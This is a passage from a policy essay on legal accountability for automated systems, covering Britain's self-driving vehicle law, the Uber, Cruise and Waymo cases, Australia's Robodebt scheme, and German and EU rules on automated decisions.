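The car may issue a "transition demand" for her to take over by the end of a set period. Her immunity ends when that period does, even if she is asleep, and she becomes answerable as a driver. The car must give her enough time to prepare, keep driving safely while she does, and stay safe if she never responds. Uber's test car, which warned its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, would not have given her enough time. The Act leaves the length of the period to regulations.

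She also loses her immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. She is still responsible for unpaid tolls, illegal parking and her own fitness to drive, so she cannot use the car to get home drunk. If she is prosecuted, she has to prove that the car was driving itself, and she does not hold the data that will be the best evidence of that.

### The standard of a careful driver

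The government must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of these principles, proposes matching this standard without exceeding it. That standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

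Under the ten draft principles, a car should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, drive predictably and stay within the limits of its design. One principle also rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which would address Woods's concern about systems that save lives overall while endangering one group.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one, and local collision records are unreliable in places. The department instead assumes that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This is uncertain, because a car could pass every test its examiners devise and later do something no careful driver would, as happened in San Francisco in 2023.

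### The duty to disclose

The company knows much more about its car's weaknesses than the government does, so the Act makes it a crime for the company to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold information it had to provide. The maximum sentence is five years. It rises to 14 if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

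Since nobody can imprison a company, regulations may require it to nominate an individual, with her consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company breaks the disclosure rules, she commits the offence too, unless she took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who consent to or connive in the offence are also guilty. The nominee is better placed than most officials who answer for a machine, because she is responsible for that information, which she can check, and not for how the car drives.

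The Act treats bad driving more leniently. A car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with a person in control, assuming nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. The government can then order the company to correct the problem, compensate people for loss or annoyance, or pay a penalty. It can also suspend the car's authorisation.

A company that disclosed everything could therefore pay a penalty for a death that might have sent a careless human driver to prison. Prison for a careless driver presumes that she could have paid more attention, so the difference is less unfair than it looks. The closest corporate equivalent is ignoring or hiding a known fault. The Act punishes hiding one, and Britain's separate law on corporate manslaughter covers the most serious management failures. That leaves a gap when a company discloses a moderate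 risk, gets its authorisation anyway, and one of its cars then kills someone because of that risk. The government shares the responsibility for such a death because it accepted the risk on everyone's behalf.

### One collision under the Act

Suppose the whole Act is in force, and a woman is reading in the driver's seat while her car drives itself through Leeds. The car turns left across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg.

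The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, whose liability rule has applied since April 2021, makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured cyclist must show that the car caused the injury, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was faulty. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that the cyclist's compensation may fall if he was partly to blame, and that the insurer can then claim against anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. If the car is uninsured, its owner has to pay.

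The police then consider the woman in the seat. If she can show that the car was driving itself and that no transition demand had run out, she has not committed careless driving. The government turns to the self-driving entity, which may have to correct the software in every car of that type. If the car had been a robotaxi and the operator's failure to follow its licensing rules had been the only cause, the government would have to pursue the operator and could not order the self-driving entity to fix the problem or compensate the cyclist.

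Separately, government inspectors can investigate the cause. The Act bars them from assigning blame, which should make engineers more willing to talk. If regulators discover that the company had test results showing its cars failed to detect cyclists when turning left and did not report them as required, the matter becomes criminal.

All of this depends on records. According to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*, insurers will need to know whether the system was on, whether it was operating within its approved limits, what its sensors detected and whether it prompted the person to take over. In September, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still listed access to this data among the most significant unsettled issues. The cyclist may have even less access, and could receive full compensation without learning why the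 car turned. Officials who use their regulatory powers to get a company's data generally cannot pass it on unless another law or regulation allows it.

### London's robotaxis and the law in force

Little of this applies yet. Only the Act's general provisions took effect when it passed in May 2024. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for automated taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026, and that from January 2027 companies may not advertise a car as "self-driving" unless the government has approved it as such. The part of the Act that creates self-driving entities and punishes concealment was still not in force, according to the official text updated to June 2026. Until cars are authorised, no user-in-charge can have immunity. Parliament must still approve the safety principles, and the full regulations are expected in late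 2027, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars operate under ordinary private hire licences rather than the new driverless permits, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. At the time, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a ride past Westminster Abbey in which the driver's hands rested in his lap while the steering wheel moved by itself.

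These drivers are on the loop, and their presence may also make it harder for injured people to claim compensation. The 2018 Act covers a car that is driving itself, meaning that no individual has to monitor it. The law firm Anthony Gold thinks a safety driver's duty to supervise probably rules out automatic payment by the insurer in most cases. An injured pedestrian might then have to prove that the driver was negligent or the software defective, a difficulty the Act was meant to remove.

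### Tempe: the driver in the dock

Wayve's drivers have much the same job as Rafaela Vasquez had. She was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A year after the crash, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

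In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents in the United States, found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and failing to guard against the complacency that develops when automation usually works. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

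Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and investigators questioned the company, but a criminal court punished only Vasquez. She was at fault, so the case is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. Still, managers chose the design and staffing that made her inattention so dangerous.

The British Act would not have protected Uber's safety driver, because her job was to watch a prototype that no authority had judged able to drive safely unwatched. The immunity begins only once a company has persuaded the government that nobody needs to watch. Until then, the safety driver bears the legal risk while the software is least proven. Regulators could reduce that risk by limiting shifts, requiring two people in each car and prosecuting companies that ignore signs of fatigue.

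### San Francisco: the company's account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a car with no one in it, operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A careful driver would pull over after a minor crash, but would also have known that someone was under the car.

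The next day, Cruise played a video of the crash at meetings with state and federal officials, but its staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said it had not seen that part of the footage, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. Cruise hired lawyers to investigate, and they found that its staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", despite problems with the internet connection. The lawyers did not conclude that the staff had intended to deceive the officials, but they criticised the company's leadership and its hostile attitude to regulators.

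The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

There was no safety driver to accuse, so the authorities had to deal with the company, and they punished it mainly for withholding information. The British disclosure offence would cover similar conduct. The aggravated version would not apply to the woman's injuries, because Cruise concealed the dragging after it happened. It could apply if a company hid one dragging and another of its cars then dragged someone else.

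### Waymo's safety record

Peer-reviewed results cover more driverless miles for Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, than for any other company. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and counted them regardless of fault. The human crash rates came from records for the same cities and kinds of road, adjusted for minor crashes not reported to the police.

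| Type of crash | Fewer than the human benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any injury, collisions between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment, collisions between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo. The Department for Transport also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo has continued the count on its website, with similar results over 127 million miles by September 2025.

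This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers on those streets. Waymo supplied the mileage and its employees did the analysis, but outsiders can check the crash reports. The evidence that the cars meet the British standard is weaker. The interval includes reductions of both 39% and 85%, so if careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, Waymo's cars could be far safer than careful drivers or less safe.

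The figures also cover too few miles to show much about deaths. American drivers kill slightly more than one person per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), so a fleet needs to drive about 3/r miles without a death before that chance falls to 5%. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety* to get 275 million miles. Average human drivers would have had about a 54% chance of killing nobody over 56.7 million miles.

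A single death can reverse the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. Including that death raises Waymo's death rate over the period from zero to about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is worse than the human average.

The results may not carry over to other cities or companies either. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that safety claims based on American cities will hold on London's complex roads. The trade association techUK replied that some of the committee's concerns don't account for how well proven the technology is. The committee has the stronger argument for now, since the draft British principles also call for data from comparable places, which London trials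 could supply.

### The 94% claim

In a 2015 summary of about 5,500 American crashes between 2005 and 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported that investigators had assigned the "critical reason" for 94% of them to a driver. The critical reason meant the last event in the chain that led to the crash, and the agency warned that it was neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Despite this warning, advocates of driverless cars often cite the figure to claim that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, which suggests that removing the driver would prevent nearly all of them.

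Suppose a driver going slightly too fast on a wet road misses a stop sign behind an overgrown tree and crashes. Her failure to stop is the last event before the crash, so it counts towards the 94%. Trimming the tree could also have prevented the crash. The Tempe crash would probably count as well, even though software was driving.

Software also makes mistakes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reexamined the same crashes in 2020. They estimated that automated cars would prevent only about a third of them if the cars' only advantages were better perception and never being drunk, drowsy or otherwise incapacitated. To prevent most of the rest, developers would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Waymo's results suggest that a company can do this, and they are far better evidence than the 94% figure.

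In Britain, human error was a contributory factor in 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. A collision can have several contributory factors, so removing the driver would not necessarily prevent all of these collisions. The government's press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) suggests that the technology "could cut out human error altogether", but the Department for Transport calls zero collisions unrealistic in the consultation itself.

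### The people behind an empty car

Robotaxis have no driver, but staff still monitor the fleet, talk to passengers and send crews to collect stranded cars. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, such as a road half closed by a fire engine, it can send a request for help and its camera views to a remote assistant, who might indicate which lane is open. Waymo says that its assistants only advise, and that the software still drives and can reject their suggestions. In early 2026, the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars.

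Each assistant covers more than 40 cars and cannot watch the road for all of them. The cars make nearly every turn and stop without human input, but the exceptions can be important. According to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent an assistant a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the signals were on. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, this was a real query, because a different answer would have led to a different action.

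Under the British definition, a car can request advice from a remote assistant and still travel autonomously, as long as nobody is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Someone who steered it remotely would be controlling it. The Act makes the licensed operator responsible for dealing with problems on the journey, so an assistant who makes one bad choice from a blurry picture should not have to answer for it alone. The government can also require the operator to produce the assistant for questioning, even if the assistant works abroad and has no other connection with Britain.

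### Trucks and traffic tickets in California

Newsom vetoed two California bills, in 2023 and 2024, that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. In 2023 he argued that the DMV already had enough authority to regulate them. An operator could take over when the software failed, and a heavy truck can do much more damage than a car. But the operator would spend hours on the highway with little to do, much like Vasquez, and the bills would have required one before anyone had shown that this made the trucks safer. The DMV has since proposed rules under which companies would test heavy trucks with a driver before running them without one.

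Driverless cars exposed a gap in California's traffic law, because police could ticket only a driver for a moving violation. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, found nobody to cite, and contacted the company instead.

Under a law that took effect on 1 July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no automatic fine, though a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to Alphabet. The stronger threat is that the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit the company's cars need to operate. For that threat to work, the DMV has to look for patterns in the notices, since fifty illegal U-turns at the same kind of junction suggest a fault in every car rather than a fluke.

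## Robodebt: a government debt scheme that removed human checks

Britain and California make robotaxi companies answer to the government, but in Australia's Robodebt scheme the government ran the software itself. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits under the name Centrelink, used an automated system to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had to repay money from benefits they had received years earlier. The system calculated many of these debts using a method that social security law did not allow, and government lawyers had raised doubts about it before the scheme began.

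### From proving a debt to disproving one

An Australian on benefits reports her earnings every fortnight, and her payment legally depends on what she earned in that fortnight. Her employer also tells the tax office what it paid her, but the period it gives can be as long as the whole financial year. When the two records disagree, she may have under-reported her income, or the records may cover different periods.

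Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog post, reproduces an account of these reviews by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle it, required the recipient's employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

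Robodebt dropped these steps. The department sent the recipient a letter telling her to explain the discrepancy online. If she did not, the system divided the total pay her employer had reported evenly across the fortnights in the period, compared the result with the benefit she had received, and raised a debt for the difference, often with a 10% penalty. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient.

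The letters were hard to answer. They asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Even people who cooperated could get a false debt, because the website invited them to confirm their annual income without warning them that the system would then average it. The debt notice did not explain the calculation.

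In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the next 13 with no income. She reports everything correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing.

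Assume she may earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. The false debt is

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

A 10% penalty would raise the debt to A$6,435. Averaging has assigned half her wages to months when she earned nothing and the benefit was supposed to help her.

The method can also go wrong for someone who claims all year. If her full benefit is A$500 and she earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, she should receive nothing and then A$500. Under averaging, she is due only A$50 each fortnight, which creates a false debt of A$400. But if she earns A$200 and then nothing, she should lose A$50 in the first fortnight. Averaging misses this because she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The method gives the right answer for anyone whose pay never varies, but people with steady pay are less likely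 to need benefits.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, was told in a memo that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should develop the plan. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

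The royal commission found in 2023 that Morrison knew the plan still relied on averaging. It also found that he let Cabinet be misled because he failed to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison, prime minister from 2018 to 2022, rejected the findings against him. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and "chose to stay silent".

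By January 2017, newspapers had reported many plainly wrong debts, and one had reported a young man's suicide. The next month, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, an employee named Taylor worried that others were misleading Campbell and emailed her about a "very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after the email.

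The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, was one of two outside bodies that could have stopped the scheme sooner. The Department of Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging but cited no statute or case. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then. His April 2017 report did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers then cited the report as proof that it was.

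The other was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove them. The department did not appeal. It looked for other evidence in each case it lost and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal could question the department and pass judgement, but the consequences were limited to the case of the person who had appealed.

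In August 2018 a law firm also advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, then advised that averaged income could not establish a debt unless other evidence showed steady earnings over exactly the dates the employer had reported. In November the government settled Deanna Amato's case, the second challenge, and the court declared that averaged tax data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Shortly before that settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data.

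### Refunds, settlements and sanctions

According to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it announced that it would refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. A class action by recipients added about A$112 million in a settlement the court approved in 2021.

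The recipients' lawyers had agreed to that sum without seeing much of the evidence. The royal commission later made thousands of internal documents public, many of them new to the lawyers. These supported a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew the conduct was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The new evidence led to a further, much larger settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, which Beach approved in June 2026. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

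Most people who repaid a Robodebt can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or apply for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. Those who never repaid can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. People who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt contributed can also claim. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

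That cost fell on taxpayers, and the officials involved faced separate inquiries. The Australian Public Service Commission examined 16 people. According to the welfare organisation ACOSS, the commission found that 12 of them had breached the public service code a total of 97 times, including 25 breaches by Campbell and Renée Leon, who had also headed the department. Neither woman could be sanctioned because both had left the public service, though they must disclose the findings if they seek government work. South Western Times' *Former agency heads escape penalties for robodebt roles* reports that four serving officials faced penalties such as fines and demotions. The commissioner said that some of the two former heads' breaches would probably have led to their dismissal.

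In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while officials prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people, including Morrison and Campbell, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions from the commission's investigation. Keeping such admissions out of court helps investigators get an explanation, but it can make it harder to punish anyone afterwards.

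### What a human reviewer would have fixed

IDM quotes the royal commission, which called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. But the kind of human involvement matters. In 2015, before the department built the website, its staff handled cases in a manual version of the scheme. If a recipient didn't reply, staff relied on the tax data to raise a debt. An officer following that procedure would have sent the woman in the example the same bill for A$5,850.

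An officer following the older procedure would have written to her employer, learned that she stopped work halfway through the year, and closed the file. The old review protected people because officers had to look for evidence and had the legal power to demand it. Software could have applied the same test by raising a debt only when it had fortnightly pay records. These records are now much easier to get because Australian employers report wages to the tax office each payday.

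The older review also limited how fast the department could make mistakes. At 20,000 files a year, reviewing the planned 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years would have taken about 43 years, so no government could have booked the savings while keeping the old procedure. The best defence of the officers' slow work is that it forced the department to choose its cases. The department had already been choosing the largest discrepancies, and the commission thought these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

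Case review would have done little about the unlawful rule. An officer could decline to apply averaging to one person, but stopping it for everybody took a lawyer, a minister or a court. Lawyers did object, but the people who proposed the scheme kept the objection from Cabinet. Reviewers would not have made senior officials listen either. The tribunal's members were human reviewers with more independence than any compliance officer, and the department worked around their decisions one case at a time.

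On paper, an official did answer for the system. The Social Security (Administration) Act lets the secretary of the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as the secretary's own. This resembles the delegated responsibility that supporters of automation recommend. But recipients had no practical way to question the secretary, and no number of lost appeals required the secretary to suspend the program. Personal consequences came only after a royal commission, when some of the people responsible had already left.

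### The case for automated government

Cary Coglianese, an administrative lawyer at the University of Pennsylvania, has long argued that automation can serve the values of public law better than officials do. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai point out that human decision-making also follows procedures, which are subject to fatigue, bias, faulty memory and group pressure. Like Lobel, they want agencies to compare software with human decision-making as it actually is. Lobel and Coglianese go further and defend a constitutional duty to automate. A slow or erratic office can deny people benefits the law promises them, so a government that keeps it when it could do better is also making a choice that harms people.

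Robodebt, like Michigan's MIDAS, would have failed any honest comparison with the reviews it replaced. But the department had promised large savings and did not properly evaluate its pilot or its manual version before the launch. Giving such an agency a duty to automate would be dangerous unless someone outside it made the comparison. Green's requirement that agencies publicly justify an algorithm before adopting it would help, as long as officials could not leave out unfavourable information, as they did with Cabinet.

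Coglianese also suggested in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions, because they carry out the goals that officials specify. Robodebt's program did follow the department's instructions, but those instructions contradicted the law Parliament had enacted. He also worried that an automated state might show people too little empathy, a concern that applies to Robodebt's letter, which gave no phone number.

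German income tax supports his view better. Since 2017, tax offices have been allowed to issue an assessment without an official looking at the return, unless something about the case calls for it. The tax code requires officials to examine the returns that the screening software flags, along with a sufficient number chosen at random. Officials must also be able to select any other return for checking, and the tax authorities must regularly test whether the selection works. A taxpayer who thinks her situation is unusual can explain it in a special field on the form, and an official must then deal with it. If she disagrees with the result, she can object free of charge within a month, and the office must re-examine the whole case.

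This is selective automation with the kind of random check that the invented benefits office needed, and it uses data that fit the question. Income tax depends on a year's earnings, so an annual wage figure from an employer is good evidence. No software can work out from that figure how much someone earned in a particular fortnight. However, German tax offices may keep the selection rules secret where publishing them would help people evade tax, which would worry the Robodebt commission.

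### Germany's line at discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, also in force since 2017, sets the country's general rule for automated government decisions. An authority may issue an administrative act, meaning a binding decision in an individual case, fully automatically only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is freedom to choose between lawful results, such as closing a restaurant or warning its owner. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is room to judge whether a vague standard applies, as when an examiner decides how good an answer is. An official has to decide both kinds of case. The rule operates alongside Article 22 of the GDPR, which also covers companies.

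Drawing the line at discretion would not obviously have covered Robodebt, though it has the appeal of keeping people for decisions in which the law asks for judgement. A decision can leave no discretion over the result and still depend on facts that are hard to establish. Once an office knows a recipient's fortnightly income, it can work out the overpayment by simple arithmetic. The department went wrong earlier, in deciding what counted as proof of that income.

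Two other parts of German law come closer to addressing the problem. Section 35a's first condition requires a legal basis for the automation, which would at least have made the scheme public. Under section 24 of the same Act, an authority that uses automatic systems must consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the system would not pick up. This still requires the person to know about the case and speak up, which many people who received Robodebt letters did not do.

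Section 35a also does not cover German welfare. Tax and social security have their own procedural codes. The social security provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, does not expressly ban automating discretion. It allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. How well this protects a claimant depends on who decides what counts as a reason.

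### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts could examine its rules. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated systems. Some of the recommendations most relevant to how Robodebt survived were that agencies bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, that the tribunal's successor publish them, and that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation.

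The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government has since changed the law so that the public service commissioner can investigate former agency heads. Work on a general framework for automated decisions has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025. In November 2026, *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, from the Vietnamese news service Tin Tức TTXVN, reported that the department had still given no date for a draft.

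Some narrower rules are in force or due to start. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials who commission new bills, states that a system making decisions under legislation needs express legal authority to do so. This resembles Germany's first condition. Social security law already had such a clause during Robodebt, but authority to use a computer does not make the rule it applies lawful. MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026) explains that from 10 December 2026 the Privacy Act will also require agencies and companies to be more open about automated decisions.

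Meanwhile, the government has continued to automate decisions. Since November 2025 a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much home care older people receive. It often underestimates what they need, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct the result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that there had been 834 requests for internal review by July 2026. It also reported that the Senate, but not the lower house, had passed a bill that would make the tool support assessors' judgement rather than replace it. In this case, assessors with the authority to change the result could plausibly fix many of the errors, because they have information about the applicant that the program may have missed.

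A separate bill on disability support would allow more automation than Germany does. Barlow, in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, reports that it would let software exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements, and that this is apparently a first for Australia. Errors would be harder to prove than Robodebt's were, because there is no equivalent of a payslip to show what daily help a disabled person reasonably needs.

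Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the bill would require agencies to tell people when automation has determined a result, let staff override the software, and strengthen oversight of the systems. The government is unlikely to support the bill while preparing its own framework.

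Such a law would have helped many Robodebt recipients, who could have learned about averaging before they entered their annual income. It would have done less about the pressure for savings that led officials to hide the legal advice. Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little to address these structural causes. Carney had sat on the tribunal, and his article on why averaging was unlawful helped prompt the 2018 legal advice that the department left in draft.

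## The European rule against solely automated decisions, and its relaxation

Robodebt left people to prove that a computer's calculation was wrong. Since 2018, by contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. A French law of 1978 had already barred officials and companies from judging someone's behaviour solely on a computer profile, and an EU directive spread a similar rule across Europe in 1995. Britain has now relaxed its version, and the European Commission wants to relax Article 22 too.

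### What Article 22 covers

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog, the rule has three conditions. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on her or affect her in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists refusing an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of a similarly significant effect, though a credit refusal does not change anyone's legal rights.

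Most targeted advertising falls outside the rule, but *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, guidance on the old Article 22 from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, allows for exceptions. One possible exception is a company repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone it knows is in debt.

A company may still let software decide alone in three situations:

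- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

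Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the rule with human dignity, because the rule protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. The exceptions serve this aim poorly, since a bank that relies on one can let software refuse an applicant and have a person review the refusal only if she asks.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for an €8,000 car loan. The bank buys her credit score from an agency, and its software refuses anyone with a score below 600. She is refused within seconds, without any employee seeing her application. All three conditions hold, so the bank needs an exception.

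The bank will probably rely on the contract, because it has to assess the applicant before it lends and cannot offer instant loans if an officer reads every file. She could reply that banks managed with loan officers for a long time, so automation is convenient rather than necessary. EU data-protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, but their guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of job applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. Consent is no easier for the bank to rely on, because it must be freely given, and the applicant's consent is hardly free if the only alternative is no loan.

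The bank must also tell her that software makes the decision, as the ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* explains. If she asks for a person to review it, an employee with the power to change the result must reconsider the case, including anything she adds. She might explain that her income dipped because she was on parental leave. The bank normally has a month to respond, and it can still refuse the loan.

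If the bank ignores her, she can complain to the data-protection authority or sue for compensation. The authority can demand information and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had turned down credit-card applications from customers with good credit ratings, and the company had not properly explained the refusals to those who asked.

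### When a credit score is a decision

In this example, the agency calculated the score and the bank refused the loan, so each could say that the other had made the decision. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, to explain her score, SCHUFA said that the lender had made the decision. It told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

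The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making a decision. The agency would then owe the applicant no explanation under these rules, and the lender would have to explain a score without being able to.

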